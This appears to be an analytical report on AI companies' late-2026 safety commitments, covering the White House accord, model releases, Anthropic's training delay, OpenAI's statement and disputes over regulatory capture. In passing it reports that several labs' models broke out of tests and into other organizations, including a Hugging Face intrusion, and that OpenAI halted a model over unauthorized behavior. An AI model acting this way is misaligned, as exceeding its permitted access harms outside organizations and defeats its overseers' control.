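On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

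The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. Two companies could both pass their audits while meeting very different standards, so each would know little about how careful the other was.

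CNA lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration set on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

These promises are easier to judge than a promise to be careful, because an auditor either has a contract by 31 December or does not. Meeting the deadlines would give the companies a small record of keeping their word. But the promises cover only oversight, so a company could keep all of them while training its next model as fast as possible.

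### What the companies released meanwhile

Customers kept receiving new models throughout the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Notice or restraint | New models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord | |
| 1 October | | Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
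| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions a training delay | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay; OpenAI calls for limits | |

Google released models especially quickly. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertised "frontier-level intelligence." Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that only selected organizations could use Argon, which it calls the most powerful of the four, and that the same program would control access to a cybersecurity version of Neon. The Free Press Journal instead says that Neon replaced Argon. On either account, Google restricted access to some models while releasing others quickly.

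OpenAI was also still competing. By mid-November it had a model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which Punto Informatico lists among those that Neon outperformed on most tests.

Releases are imperfect evidence of restraint in training, because a model that appears in October may have finished its main training months earlier. Google could have slowed its next training run after reading Amodei's essay with no visible effect by November. The table shows that the companies kept releasing models, but not whether they postponed later ones.

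METR's review of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the pace of development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October, beginning during the company's summer of security work. Anthropic's pauses were too small to prevent an overall acceleration, though it might have moved even faster without them.

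### Two statements on 30 November

Anthropic announced another experiment along with its training delay. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The law he proposes might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

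Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone will check or publish a log of how staff use the new model. An embedded evaluator could do both. Without one, a rival would have to trust both Anthropic's honesty and its judgement about borderline projects.

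OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. The company proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and evidence of adequate safeguards before each new level of capability. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Like Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed AI could be safe, this commitment depends on a judgement that outsiders can't observe.

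OpenAI said in the statement that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It cited its September pause in training and testing its most capable models, which it said came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI wrote this after a summer of disclosures, the public debate over Amodei's September essay and a signed accord, so it evidently could not tell from those notices whether other labs' standards were comparable. It also had a motive to stress its ignorance, since it was arguing for shared standards.

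OpenAI tried to fill part of the gap by publishing how its models' perplexity had changed over time, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive. The figures may help regulators agree on thresholds, but they also give competitors information about capability, which in the race models can make close competitors less careful when a small lead is decisive.

### Did restraint spread from one company to another?

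If notices had produced joint restraint, at least one developer should have delayed something after a rival's notice, with no incident of its own to explain the delay. The summer pauses don't meet this standard. Anthropic disclosed its pause after OpenAI's, but both companies' models had broken into other organizations, so either company might have paused even without a rival.

Altman was clearly responding to a rival when he promised to admit evaluators, but his promise offered transparency, not delay. OpenAI's statement of 30 November announced no new pause, although Anthropic had told investors about its training delay five weeks earlier, which gave rivals time to respond. Google released Neon during those five weeks.

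Anthropic's training delay comes closest to passing the test. Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted it, but he had already named the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. A rival's accident therefore probably contributed to the delay. However, Amodei did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of the accident. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, and he cited METR's independent investigation of how the agents had behaved. The case is better evidence that checked reports influence developers than that unverified notices do.

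The delay was also not joint restraint in the full sense, because Anthropic did not make it conditional on what anyone else did. Its rivals could benefit from the delay whether or not they waited too.

Some developers may have matched a competitor's restraint without saying so publicly. The subscribers' lawsuit over the September essay gives companies good reason not to say that they held back because a competitor did. A developer that delayed a training run in response to a rival might call the decision purely internal or say nothing. This reason for silence makes the absence of admitted cases less conclusive, but it is not evidence that hidden cases exist.

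### Did each company respond to its own incidents?

The timing of the summer pauses fits this explanation well. Both companies had just learned that their models could break out of a test, and they had repairs to make before they could safely continue. OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra in September also started inside the company, with its researchers' worries about the model's unauthorized behavior.

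Not every developer stopped releases after an incident. Google disclosed its break-ins on 18 September and introduced Argon 13 days later, with restricted access. The break-ins had happened in May, so Google may have made its repairs well before the disclosure. A developer's response may also depend on how severe the incident was, how much attention it attracted, and whether the problem affected training or only the test environment.

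The explanation also doesn't account for the longest delays. By Amodei's account, Anthropic began holding back Mythos months before the July disclosures because of what the model could do. The November postponement was meant to improve theft protection and alignment before anything went wrong. In those cases Anthropic seems to have acted on forecasts of danger, which may have been sincere but which outsiders can't verify the way they can verify a break-in.

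### Were the statements good for business?

The best-known accusation of this kind came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Such a strategy seeks rules that burden smaller competitors.

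Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei believed what they were saying. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology that worried them. Sincere people can therefore run a company that profits from how it describes the danger.

Trump's objection in September was almost the reverse of Sacks's. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin Anthropic, asking for them makes little sense as a way to gain an advantage. If they would mainly burden smaller rivals, the capture charge is more plausible but the threat of bankruptcy is not. A regulator needs to work out which effect is more likely before it can tell whether Anthropic is biased towards more delay or less.

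Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case based on dates. Clark's warning about AI that builds itself appeared on 4 June, three days after Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and the second essay came out 11 days after the listing. The blog concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic launched so many products and reached so many financial milestones in 2026 that almost any warning would have appeared close to one.

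Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus before the listing, under a heading that warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. This answers part of the charge, because it shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. It presented the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as an example of responsibility, and both descriptions can be accurate. But companies routinely list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic expected the delay to hurt much.

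The early disclosure also makes the share price harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI. Investors may have liked the essay, but those who had read the prospectus already knew of a delay, so the jump is weak evidence that investors reward delay itself.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately is more damaging. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if the model risked causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The Commerce Department would have needed a federal judge's approval, and no other agency could have ordered a halt. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. On 30 November Amodei asked for much more, including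 a power to block models that reach set capability levels without matching safeguards.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said that some of the ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legal language, and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accepts that a draft bill is an opening request but considers this one a bad sign, because it suggests that Anthropic would settle for very little.

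The draft set a high bar for government action and limited the states. A company that wanted to burden newcomers would have reason to seek demanding rules, so the draft looks more like an attempt to keep regulation predictable and light. If that was the aim, a regulator should worry less that Anthropic exaggerates danger to hold back rivals and more that it understates how much intervention the danger requires.

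In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compares AI companies' promises with Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018, which she thinks served mainly to delay government scrutiny. She describes Amodei's plan as letting the companies police themselves. That is only partly fair, since his September essay asked governments to make other leading developers admit evaluators too. Her comparison applies better to the accord, which Trump described as self-policing.

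Other critics think the proposals are too weak, whatever their motive. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, responded to the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Amodei agrees that laws are needed, but not a ban. He writes, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His own measures bind only Anthropic, and Altman's promise shows that a rival may copy the ones that take little time. A law would also cover developers that neither man's example persuades. The accord leaves legislation for later, stating that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.
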